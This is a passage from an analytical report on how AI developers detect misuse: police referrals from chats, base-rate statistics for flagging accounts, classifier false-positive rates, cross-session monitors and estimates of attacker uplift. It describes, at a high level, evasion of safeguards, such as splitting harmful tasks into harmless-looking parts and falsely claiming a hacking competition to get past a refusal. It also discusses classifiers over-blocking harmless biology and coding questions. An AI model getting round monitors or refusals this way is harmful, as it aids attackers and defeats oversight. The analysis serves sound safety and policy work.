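In both the Brazilian and Florida cases, the investigators also received only the user's messages. The Brazilian man's lawyer complains that OpenAI left out ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies protects nobody's privacy except perhaps the company's, and the replies can change what a message means. A violent sentence looks different if the model had just asked the user to continue a story, or if the user was rejecting the model's advice to calm down.

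The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and covering July to December 2026, could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to breaking down referrals by country or result. The most useful figure would be how often the police looked into a referral and found nothing to worry about, which OpenAI can publish only if the police share their findings.

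### What a mistaken referral costs

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they have no intention of acting on. If they expect a police visit, some will stop sharing these thoughts, and others will switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no developer can see their conversations. A chatbot might have persuaded some of those who go quiet to get help. Nobody has measured how many users this affects, so it's a reasonable worry but not yet a strong argument against referring the clearest cases to the police.

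Altman's comparison with doctors supports restraint less than it seems to, because a patient's privacy has limits. In its 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone has a duty to take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while OpenAI's reviewers mostly have only the text.

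A visit from the police can be dangerous, especially if the officers expect an armed man. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead an unarmed man at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing at his address. A referral from an AI company is better evidence than an anonymous call, but it can still send officers to the wrong person, because several people may share the account or someone may have stolen it.

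The early view also assumes that the police can clear up a mistake, but a case the New York Times reported in 2022 shows why that may not be enough. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where the company's software flagged them as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant, searched the account's contents and concluded that he had committed no crime. He appealed, but Google still refused to restore the account, so he lost his emails, his family photos and his phone number.

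A developer also has options between doing nothing and calling the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI also announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when they may need support. A parent or friend knows far more about the user than a reviewer does, and is less frightening than a police officer. But these alerts only work if someone has set them up, and a relative may be the intended victim, as two of the dead in Tumbler Ridge were.

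### Where the law requires a report

American companies have much less discretion over reporting child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires an online service that learns of apparent material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), although the service doesn't have to search for it. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, so this is not a count of offenders.

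US federal law generally permits but does not require companies to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act lets a company give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Canada's privacy law doesn't require private companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour either. The police can ask for data in an emergency, but they have to know about the emergency first. Governments made only 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026.

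Lawmakers could require reports of threats too, as Giansante wants, but threats are harder to define. Possessing abuse material is usually a crime in itself, and software can match many files against known images. A violent fantasy is usually legal, and there is no database to match it against, so a reviewer has to predict what its author will do. The father's photographs were new images that somebody had to interpret, which made them more like a threatening chat than a known file. A law that penalized only missed reports would push companies to report more cases like his.

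NCMEC's role as an intermediary between the companies and the police may be easier to copy than the duty to report. Giansante reports that Canada's AI minister and Altman discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police. Such a panel could apply one threshold to every company, as Eby wants, and dismiss weak cases before an officer visits anyone. But more strangers would read the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

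## Whether rare misuse can be picked out of ordinary use

The number of harmless people whose conversations such a panel would read depends mostly on how rare dangerous people are. The same is true of flags for hacking, fraud or weapons. When harmless accounts vastly outnumber harmful ones, a detector that classifies 99% of accounts correctly can still be wrong about almost every account it flags.

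### Bayes' rule and the password stealer

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which compare how likely something is to be true with how likely it is to be false:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The earlier account with the password stealer and the file of credentials can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts doing security work and 100 of them are operational, meaning that their users are already attacking real victims. The base-rate odds that any one account is operational are then 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A detector catches 90% of the operational accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is 90.

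The detector flags 9,999 other accounts along with the 90 operational ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. A flagged account is about 90 times as likely to be operational as an average account, but it is still almost certainly not operational.

More evidence can raise this probability. Suppose the credential file holds thousands of entries from unrelated real organisations, and such files are 50 times as common among flagged operational accounts as among other flagged accounts. The probability rises to about 31%. If the user also paid with a stolen card, which is 20 times as common among operational accounts, it rises to about 90%. The table gives one set of counts that fits these ratios. Half of the flagged operational accounts have such a file, compared with 1% of the other flagged accounts. Among accounts with such a file, 40% of the operational ones and 2% of the others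 used a stolen card.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new sign | Operational accounts | Other accounts | Probability of operational misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security work only | – | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Detector flag | 90 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| File of real credentials | 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Stolen card | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |

A developer who waited for all three signs would be right nine times out of ten, but would miss 82 of the 100 operational accounts. A missing sign is also evidence, though often weak. If a flagged account had no such file, the probability that it was operational would drop from 0.9% to about 0.45%.

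The formula can also be used to calculate how strong a flag has to be. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violence, calculates that a flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 to be right half the time at a base rate of 1%, and at least 9,999 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The paper estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, in a Florida county where the base rate was 17.3%. At that base rate, the high-risk flag would be right about 47% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would be right about once in 2,300 flags.

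### Signs that repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios only works if each sign adds something new. Suppose the second sign is another classifier that reads the same text, instead of the credential file. On its own, it catches 90% of operational accounts and wrongly flags 1.8% of the rest, which is again a ratio of 50. A reviewer who multiplied the ratios would again get a probability of 31%.

But both classifiers react to the same mentions of saved passwords and antivirus software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If 60% of the first classifier's false flags also set off the second, both flag 81 operational accounts and 5,999 others, so an account flagged by both has a 1.3% chance of being operational. Once the first classifier has flagged an account, a flag from the second has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

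*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) measured this overlap in the unrelated field of ship tracking, with two checks for disguised uncrewed boats. One used a vessel's speed and the other used how fast it was closing in. They raised false alarms in 2.8% and 4.3% of the harmless test cases. Of the speed check's 21 false alarms, 16 also set off the other check, compared with about one if the errors had been independent.

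Adding more indicators of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) built a screening system from the census records of 30,162 people and treated all of them as innocent. The system flagged anyone who matched enough of 15 indicators, which included a high income, a managerial job and long working hours. These traits often go together, so one ordinary career can produce several matches. A penetration tester's job may likewise involve renting servers, using a privacy-focused email provider and asking about malware.

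Signs from different sources are more likely to add information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work. The filters combined a classifier run on the conversation with a probe, a small classifier run on the AI model's internal activity while it answers. The two picked up complementary signals, and the combination resisted attacks better than either did alone. This is good evidence that they miss different attacks, but they could still wrongly flag the same biologists. A payment record or a victim's report is less closely tied to the conversation text than either classifier's output.

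### The wrong comparison group

A false-positive rate applies only to people like those in the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A developer who applied the first figure to professional chemists could underestimate their false-positive rate by a factor of 17.

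The password-stealer detector could have the same problem. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of security accounts on average but 30% of authorised testers' accounts. If a reviewer knows that the user is either a tester or a criminal, the flag's likelihood ratio is 3 rather than 90.

The base rate also depends on which group of accounts the reviewer starts from. If the developer has 100 million accounts and the same 100 are operational, the base rate is 1 in a million among all accounts and 1 in 10,000 among those doing security work. Either is a reasonable starting point, but a reviewer who starts from 1 in 10,000 has already used the fact that the account does security work and can't count it again as a suspicious sign. Starting from a group like the 832 banned accounts would be much worse, because Anthropic had already judged that all of them were misusing Claude.

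### Axelsson's result

Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, applied Bayes' rule to software that watches networks for break-ins, first at a conference in 1999 and then in a 2000 article. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical small network with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records, so only 2 in every 100,000 records relate to an intrusion.

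Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, because there would be about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Catching more intrusions makes little difference. If a detector with the 1-in-100,000 rate caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real, compared with 66% for one that caught them all.

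Axelsson also worried that security officers who saw too many false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones. No one had tested this for intrusion alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

He then compared his requirement with published tests. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to his requirement, but they caught far fewer of the attacks that their designers hadn't seen before. The tests also used simulated traffic.

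In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, writes that the fallacy "remains in effect" for later detectors and that there is still no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. A better detector can meet Axelsson's requirement in a particular setting, but the requirement gets stricter as misuse gets rarer.

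A developer can judge an account over weeks, which is an advantage over Axelsson's security officer, who has only a handful of log records. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem, that few users are hackers, and proposes waiting for a time after a signal instead of acting on every one. Waiting helps if new signals add information, but ten flags on ten versions of the same question provide little more information than one.

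### Published error rates

The published figures for AI safety systems are easy to misread because they are percentages of different things. Two of the figures in the table below concern Fable 5. One comes from Anthropic's early data, as relayed by Tech Jack Solutions, and the other from a small experiment that an unnamed tester on the site seconds0 ran before Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results of appeals against its bans, which are the closest thing to an error rate for whole accounts.

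| Source | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% flagged, against 0.38% for the earlier system | All live traffic in a trial, harmful or not |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 1.50% and 26.05% wrongly flagged | Chemistry questions from two academic tests |
| Tech Jack Solutions | Under 5% sent to a weaker model | Fable 5 sessions |
| seconds0 | 36% blocked | 120 harmless multiple-choice questions put to Fable 5 |
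| Anthropic | 10.6% overturned | Appeals against bans, January to June 2026 |

The 0.05% is the share of exchanges that were flagged, including any that were real attempts at weapons work. Even so, if one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt, at most 2% of the flags could be correct. The share of people flagged could be much higher than 0.05%. If flags fell at random, someone who had 1,000 exchanges with the model would have a 39% chance of at least one. In practice the flags probably cluster on people who work with dangerous subjects, so most heavy users would have none and some biologists would have many.

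The Fable 5 figures vary widely by subject. In the seconds0 test, the classifier blocked every high-school biology question, 73% of the virology questions and none in mathematics or philosophy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows that the classifier sent 100% of ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, to a weaker model. A session average under 5% therefore understates how often biologists and some programmers are affected.

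Anthropic accepted many of these errors deliberately. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The company had just trained a new classifier that blocked a reported method of bypassing the safeguards more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A wide margin makes sense when the only consequence of a flag is that a weaker model gives one answer, but it also makes each flag weaker evidence about the user.

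Anthropic uses "false positive" here in a narrower sense than in the password-stealer example, to mean a request that a classifier blocks but isn't supposed to. It sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. High-risk dual use includes lateral movement and exploit development, which are everyday work for professional testers, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block them. Anthropic can therefore count blocking an authorised tester as correct, so even a classifier with no false positives in this sense would flag many innocent people.

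In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often as those that were appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, since someone with hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but some honest users will also not have appealed. Calculating a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless accounts that were banned rather than the share of bans that were mistaken, would also require knowing how many harmless accounts there are.

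### Watching many conversations

Researchers have tested several ways to catch users who split a harmful project across many conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations. The monitor helped, but users who divided a task into harmless-looking parts could still often get past it.

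*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tests a different design, which relies on what the AI produced and ignores what users say about their purpose. A language model checks the output of each session against an expert-written list of the components of known attacks. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords and code that sends emails. Magnet combines the components found across all of a user's sessions and flags the user once there are enough for any one attack.

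In a test with 336 scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet, which looks across sessions, caught 75.0%. A simpler detector that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so the results are good evidence for looking across sessions but weaker evidence for Magnet's particular design.

Magnet's precision, calculated from its other scores, is about 95%, but Isak and Dressman used a balanced set of scenarios. If half were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 21. At that ratio, only about one flag in 480 would be correct in the password-stealer example, where 1 account in 10,000 is operational.

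The harmless scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, so the test doesn't show how Magnet would treat security professionals. A company that runs phishing drills for its clients would legitimately collect every component on the list. Magnet also never removes a component, so an honest programmer who uses the model every day has more chances to complete a set than one who uses it once a month. Before using such a system to ban users, a developer should test it on busy professional accounts.

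In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, each a single long conversation. They used scores that don't depend on how common misuse is in the test. When users had divided a harmful task into parts, monitors that judged the agent's actions rated the harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

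However, Pramod and colleagues measured how many attacks the monitors caught while allowing false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, the password-stealer example would produce almost 100,000 false flags, so even a monitor that caught all 100 operational accounts would have a precision of 0.1%. The monitors were also poor at flagging these divided tasks between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack, and a later flag may justify a ban but won't recover stolen data.

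OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals across a user's conversations. It also describes training that lets the model refuse more dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The card reports gains on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that the error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so they can't show how many of the flagged users are dangerous.

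### Why ban counts can't supply the base rate

All these calculations need a base rate, and the number of bans is a poor substitute because it changes too much for reasons unrelated to how common misuse is. Anthropic counted 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 report), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 report) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 report). The figure then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million. Misuse is very unlikely to have become eight times as common in six months. Better detection, more users or a campaign against mass-produced fake accounts could each explain part of the increase.

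The count also mixes different offences. The August 2025 report mentions only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 reports also include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. One person can add a hundred bans by opening a hundred accounts, and a ban on a reseller relay may cut off dozens of people but count only once. OpenAI's figures under European law have similar problems. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions.

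Misuse isn't counted if nobody looks for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and a setting that disabled blocking also stopped flags from being recorded. The lack of flags from those 133 million exchanges is therefore not evidence that they were harmless.

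Published case studies are even less representative. WDBO quotes Anthropic's warning that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel examples and "aren't typical misuse."

The raw number of flags doesn't solve the problem either, because a small error in the false-positive rate greatly changes the estimated number of operational accounts. In the password-stealer example, the developer sees 10,089 flags. If the detector catches 90% of operational accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there are 100 operational accounts. If it wrongly flags 0.95% of the rest, the same number of flags means there are about 660.

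### Estimating the base rate

The most direct method is a random audit, in which reviewers examine randomly chosen accounts, whether or not a detector has flagged them. But finding rare misuse this way requires a large sample. If 1 account in 10,000 is operational, an audit of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of finding none. If it found none, the developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.3%, or 3,000 accounts in a million. To expect ten cases, the developer would have to review 100,000 accounts.

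A developer can reduce the work by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate. For example, reviewers could examine every account with a high risk score, 1 in 100 of those with medium scores and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Each operational account they find in the middle group then stands for about 100. Reviewers still have to sample some accounts from the lowest group, because otherwise the developer would be assuming that the detector misses nothing there.

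If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless accounts to be operational, an audit of 1,000 accounts will produce about ten false cases, while the expected number of real ones is 0.1. Auditors should therefore look for corroboration before they count an account as operational. They also can't audit the content of accounts with zero data retention. For other accounts, a random audit requires reading the conversations of people nobody suspects.

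Privacy-preserving summaries avoid some of that intrusion. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations without private details, groups similar summaries and gives analysts a description of each group. This is a good way to estimate how many accounts do security work, and so to choose the right comparison group. It can also reveal systematic false alarms, as when Anthropic found that its systems were flagging job seekers' CVs and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics.

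Clio is much less useful for counting the criminals. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups with too few users, which may be where a rare kind of misuse would appear. It might also put the 100 operational accounts in the example into a large group with a label like "testing security software", because their requests look the same as everyone else's.

To find misuse it missed, a developer could sample accounts that its reviewers had cleared, along with some that no detector had flagged, and check after six months whether any had turned up in victims' records, other companies' investigations or arrests. It would have to keep enough data to recognise the accounts, which is difficult if it deletes its logs after 30 days. An account that doesn't turn up may still have been used in an attack, since many victims never find out who attacked them.

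Outside reports can also give a rough total of operational accounts. Suppose victims' records identify 20 of them, and the detector had already flagged 18 of those. That suggests it catches 90% of operational accounts, so if reviewers have confirmed 90 of its flags, there are about 100 in all. But this assumes the outside reports are a fair sample. Clumsy criminals are more likely both to set off a detector and to leave traces with their victims, so the detector probably catches less than 90% of all operational accounts, and the real total is probably higher than 100.

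## Whether account activity shows what an adversary can do

A developer that had found all 100 operational accounts in the password-stealer example would still need to know which account holders could do the most damage. A reviewer who judges this by how skilled the work looks may mostly be seeing the model's skill, because a model can now write expert code for someone who couldn't have written any of it.

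### What a log reveals about skill

A user's own skill is what they could do without the model, whereas their capability includes the model's help. An experienced intruder and a beginner might each use a model to break into the same company in an afternoon. Their capability is about the same, but the beginner gets far more uplift, because without the model the intruder would have needed a few days and the beginner would have failed.

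The best evidence of a user's own skill is the knowledge they bring to the conversation, such as the detailed knowledge of Windows in some of the 2025 malware developers' prompts. This evidence is weaker than it was, because users can now download expert knowledge for the model to use. Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers experimenting with a public add-on for Claude's coding agent that contains knowledge from over 85,000 past software vulnerabilities. The add-on helps the model analyse code more like an experienced researcher, regardless of how much the user knows.

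Mistakes that users don't notice can reveal more about their skill than good work does. OpenAI judged one apparently China-linked group competent but unsophisticated, partly because its members discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic and then used a simple fixed key. They also left implausible contact details in their phishing emails. Catching the model's mistakes is good evidence of skill. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, had to check results that Claude had overstated. But agents increasingly test and repair their own work, which leaves fewer mistakes for users to catch.

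A refusal shows what a user didn't get from that model, and what the user does next can indicate how much they know. When ChatGPT refused the malware developers' direct requests, they asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere, which takes some understanding of the finished program. By contrast, a China-linked hacker whom Gemini had refused got help by claiming to be in a hacking competition, which took no technical skill.

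Results that the user brings back are the best evidence of capability, because they show whether the work succeeded. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Without such results, a reviewer may mistake a program that fails on a real target for one that works.

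None of these traces measures uplift directly, because the log doesn't contain the attempt the user would have made without the model. The closest substitute is the user's own earlier work. If someone pastes in a program that doesn't run and ends the session with one that does, a reviewer can see what the model added, but not whether the user could have fixed the program with help from a web forum.

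### Why skilled work no longer points to a skilled user

An early example was a ransomware seller described in Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. The seller, based in Britain, offered ready-made packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, with strong encryption and ways of avoiding security software. Buyers would have had good reason to think the seller was a capable programmer. But Anthropic could see how the seller had made the product, and concluded that the seller couldn't build or fix its core components without Claude.

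By September 2026, Anthropic was claiming more generally that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One of its examples is GTG-50014, its name for several suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. One French-speaking member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate copied login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

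This speed and breadth would once have suggested a large, well-funded team. But the French-speaking member exposed the address of one of their own servers, several access tokens and the login details for a proxy, which looks more like an amateur's mistake. An amateur could still have worked this quickly and broadly if agents did most of the work. Anthropic writes that such operators often may not understand the systems they have broken into, and leave the details to the AI.

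The ShinyHunters case is better evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill. The group already had a record of large data thefts, so its affiliates may have been experienced criminals who could now rob more companies. The same caution applies to the Chinese espionage group whose members included two computing undergraduates. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month. That would once have suggested a specialist laboratory, but the students already had some relevant training. The ransomware seller is the clearest example here of someone doing work they didn't understand.

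Skilled work can lose its value as evidence of who an adversary is if AI narrows the gap between groups. Suppose that 20% of state-backed groups and 1% of criminals used to have an exploit for a flaw nobody else knew about. Finding one would have favoured a state-backed group by a likelihood ratio of 20. If AI raises those shares to 60% and 30%, the ratio drops to 2, even though such exploits become much more common. In the study of 832 banned accounts, apparent skill likewise correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score.

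Anthropic goes further and argues that intent is now the main difference between state-backed and other attackers. This is true of the cases it describes, but Anthropic mostly sees attackers who use Claude. A state's best hackers may use a model of their own, or none, and could still be far ahead of everyone else. Investigators also have other evidence of who is behind an attack. In the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, Anthropic suspected a Russian state link partly because of the group's targets and working methods.

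### How much the model can supply

Recent tests suggest that the user may need to contribute very little. The AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

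The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

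An ordinary customer might not be able to do the same to a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

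Even so, the range result makes it much harder to infer skill from an account. A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. In early tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had this ability. If someone typed such a goal and waited, the account would be full of expert work but contain almost no evidence of the user's own skill.

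A developer should therefore assume that anyone who gets past the safeguards can do at least what the model can do alone. An expert may still get more out of the model, but a user's lack of skill is no longer very reassuring.

### Estimating uplift

Anthropic assesses the uplift in an intrusion by speed (how quickly the attacker gets in and takes what they want), scale (how many victims they can handle) and depth (whether they can do things that were previously beyond them). Account activity is decent evidence of what happened with the model, but to estimate uplift, the developer also has to guess what would have happened without it.

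The table shows how much depends on that guess. It describes an invented criminal who breaks into companies, with different tools available.

| Tools available | Time to first break-in | Companies in a month | Can attack unfamiliar cloud systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tools | 14 days | 2 | No |
| Those tools and a free AI model | 2 days | 25 | Sometimes |
| Those tools and the developer's model | 1 day | 40 | Yes |

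Compared with public hacking tools alone, the developer's model makes the criminal 14 times as fast, gives them 20 times as many victims and lets them attack systems they otherwise couldn't. Compared with the free model, it makes them twice as fast and gives them 60% more victims. The developer's logs contain evidence only for the last row.

The free model is increasingly the right comparison, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The gap has since narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder. The institute warns that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the big jumps that closed ones made in the spring of 2026. A new model may therefore provide a lot of uplift when it comes out and much less once people can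 download an equivalent, even if users keep making the same requests.

Many attackers already use several models. The hacktivist's agents checked findings from different AI models, and the China-linked phishing group asked ChatGPT how it could automate more of its work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group did so. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another China-linked group that ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into. An attacker who has two good models and loses one may be able to do almost as much with the other. Both developers could then correctly report that their own model provided little uplift, even if losing both models would leave the attacker helpless.

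Developers can estimate average uplift more rigorously by giving the same task to two groups of volunteers, only one of which has the model. But a particular criminal may have more experience, more time or better contacts than the volunteers. For a real campaign, the developer usually has to rely on an investigator's judgement, such as Jacob Klein's estimate of the team that GTG-1002 would have needed without Claude. Such estimates are useful if the investigator states which other tools they assumed the adversary could have used.

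### The developers' verdicts from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings on this subject in February 2024. They described five state-linked groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models for research, translation, coding help and drafting phishing messages. Microsoft had not seen any particularly novel attacks, and OpenAI thought its models offered only limited, incremental help beyond existing tools. That was a reasonable assessment of the models at the time. Google reached a similar one in January 2025, when it found productivity gains rather than new capabilities.

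OpenAI still took much the same view in October 2025, when it reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it, and that it had found no evidence of novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic had used a different comparison two months earlier in its finding about the ransomware seller, which is why the two findings appear to conflict. OpenAI asked whether people could have got the same capability from public resources, while Anthropic asked whether this particular seller could have built the product without AI. A published technique can still be out of reach for someone who can't program, so Anthropic's comparison is better for judging what a particular user can do.

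OpenAI's point about existing ways of working was already out of date as a description of attackers in general, because the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic had detected in September 2025, ran on a system built around Claude. The point may have been true of the accounts OpenAI had banned, but those accounts didn't represent what attackers were doing elsewhere. OpenAI's finding about novelty has held up better. In September 2026, Anthropic still found that none of the intrusions it described depended on an entirely new technique, and attributed the change to speed, scale and cost.

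In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to using AI-enabled malware in live operations. Its evidence included PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian program that used a model to generate commands to run on victims' computers. The method was new but added little capability, since the program's developer could have written the commands by hand. Google itself called such techniques nascent. Its next report, in February 2026, again described productivity gains, this time for the last three months of 2025. The November announcement was right about where attackers were heading, but it was premature as a description of what most of them were doing.

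Google Threat Intelligence Group reported stronger evidence in May 2026. It described "industrial-scale" use of AI and the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This one bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool, although the attacker also needed a valid login. Google's evidence for AI involvement included textbook-style explanations in the code and an invented severity score. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, in which case activity on its own accounts would not have revealed the exploit.

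In the same report, Google was more sceptical about propaganda, where it had seen no breakthrough from AI. That assessment has held up so far. Anthropic's September cases covered operations on six continents, and most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. State media that already had an audience had the widest reach.

Google's September 2026 report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, described an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a team of AI agents. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations. In its coverage of the report, ITPro compared the campaign's scale with that of larger groups with more resources.

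SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies this attacker as TeamPCP, a group that had been attacking software supply chains since March and had written its own malware. But SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes only a suspected financially motivated actor, and ITPro doesn't name a group either. If the attacker was TeamPCP, the campaign shows how much faster experienced criminals can work with AI, but if it was a newcomer, the campaign is evidence of much greater uplift.

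In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold", as attackers moved from basic prompting to autonomous teams of agents. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", on a page that also promotes Google's AI security products. The cases from September make this claim plausible for the technical work. But in the operations Anthropic described, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money, and in several of the most serious break-ins a human directed every step.

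### Adversaries, models or better detection

Better models explain a large part of the change in these verdicts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks nearly six times as long after a year. A group could therefore have become much more capable between Google's two November reports without learning anything.

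Malware that calls an AI model can improve when the model does, without further work by its author. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code, always requested the latest stable version of the model. If it had worked, each new Gemini release could have improved it.

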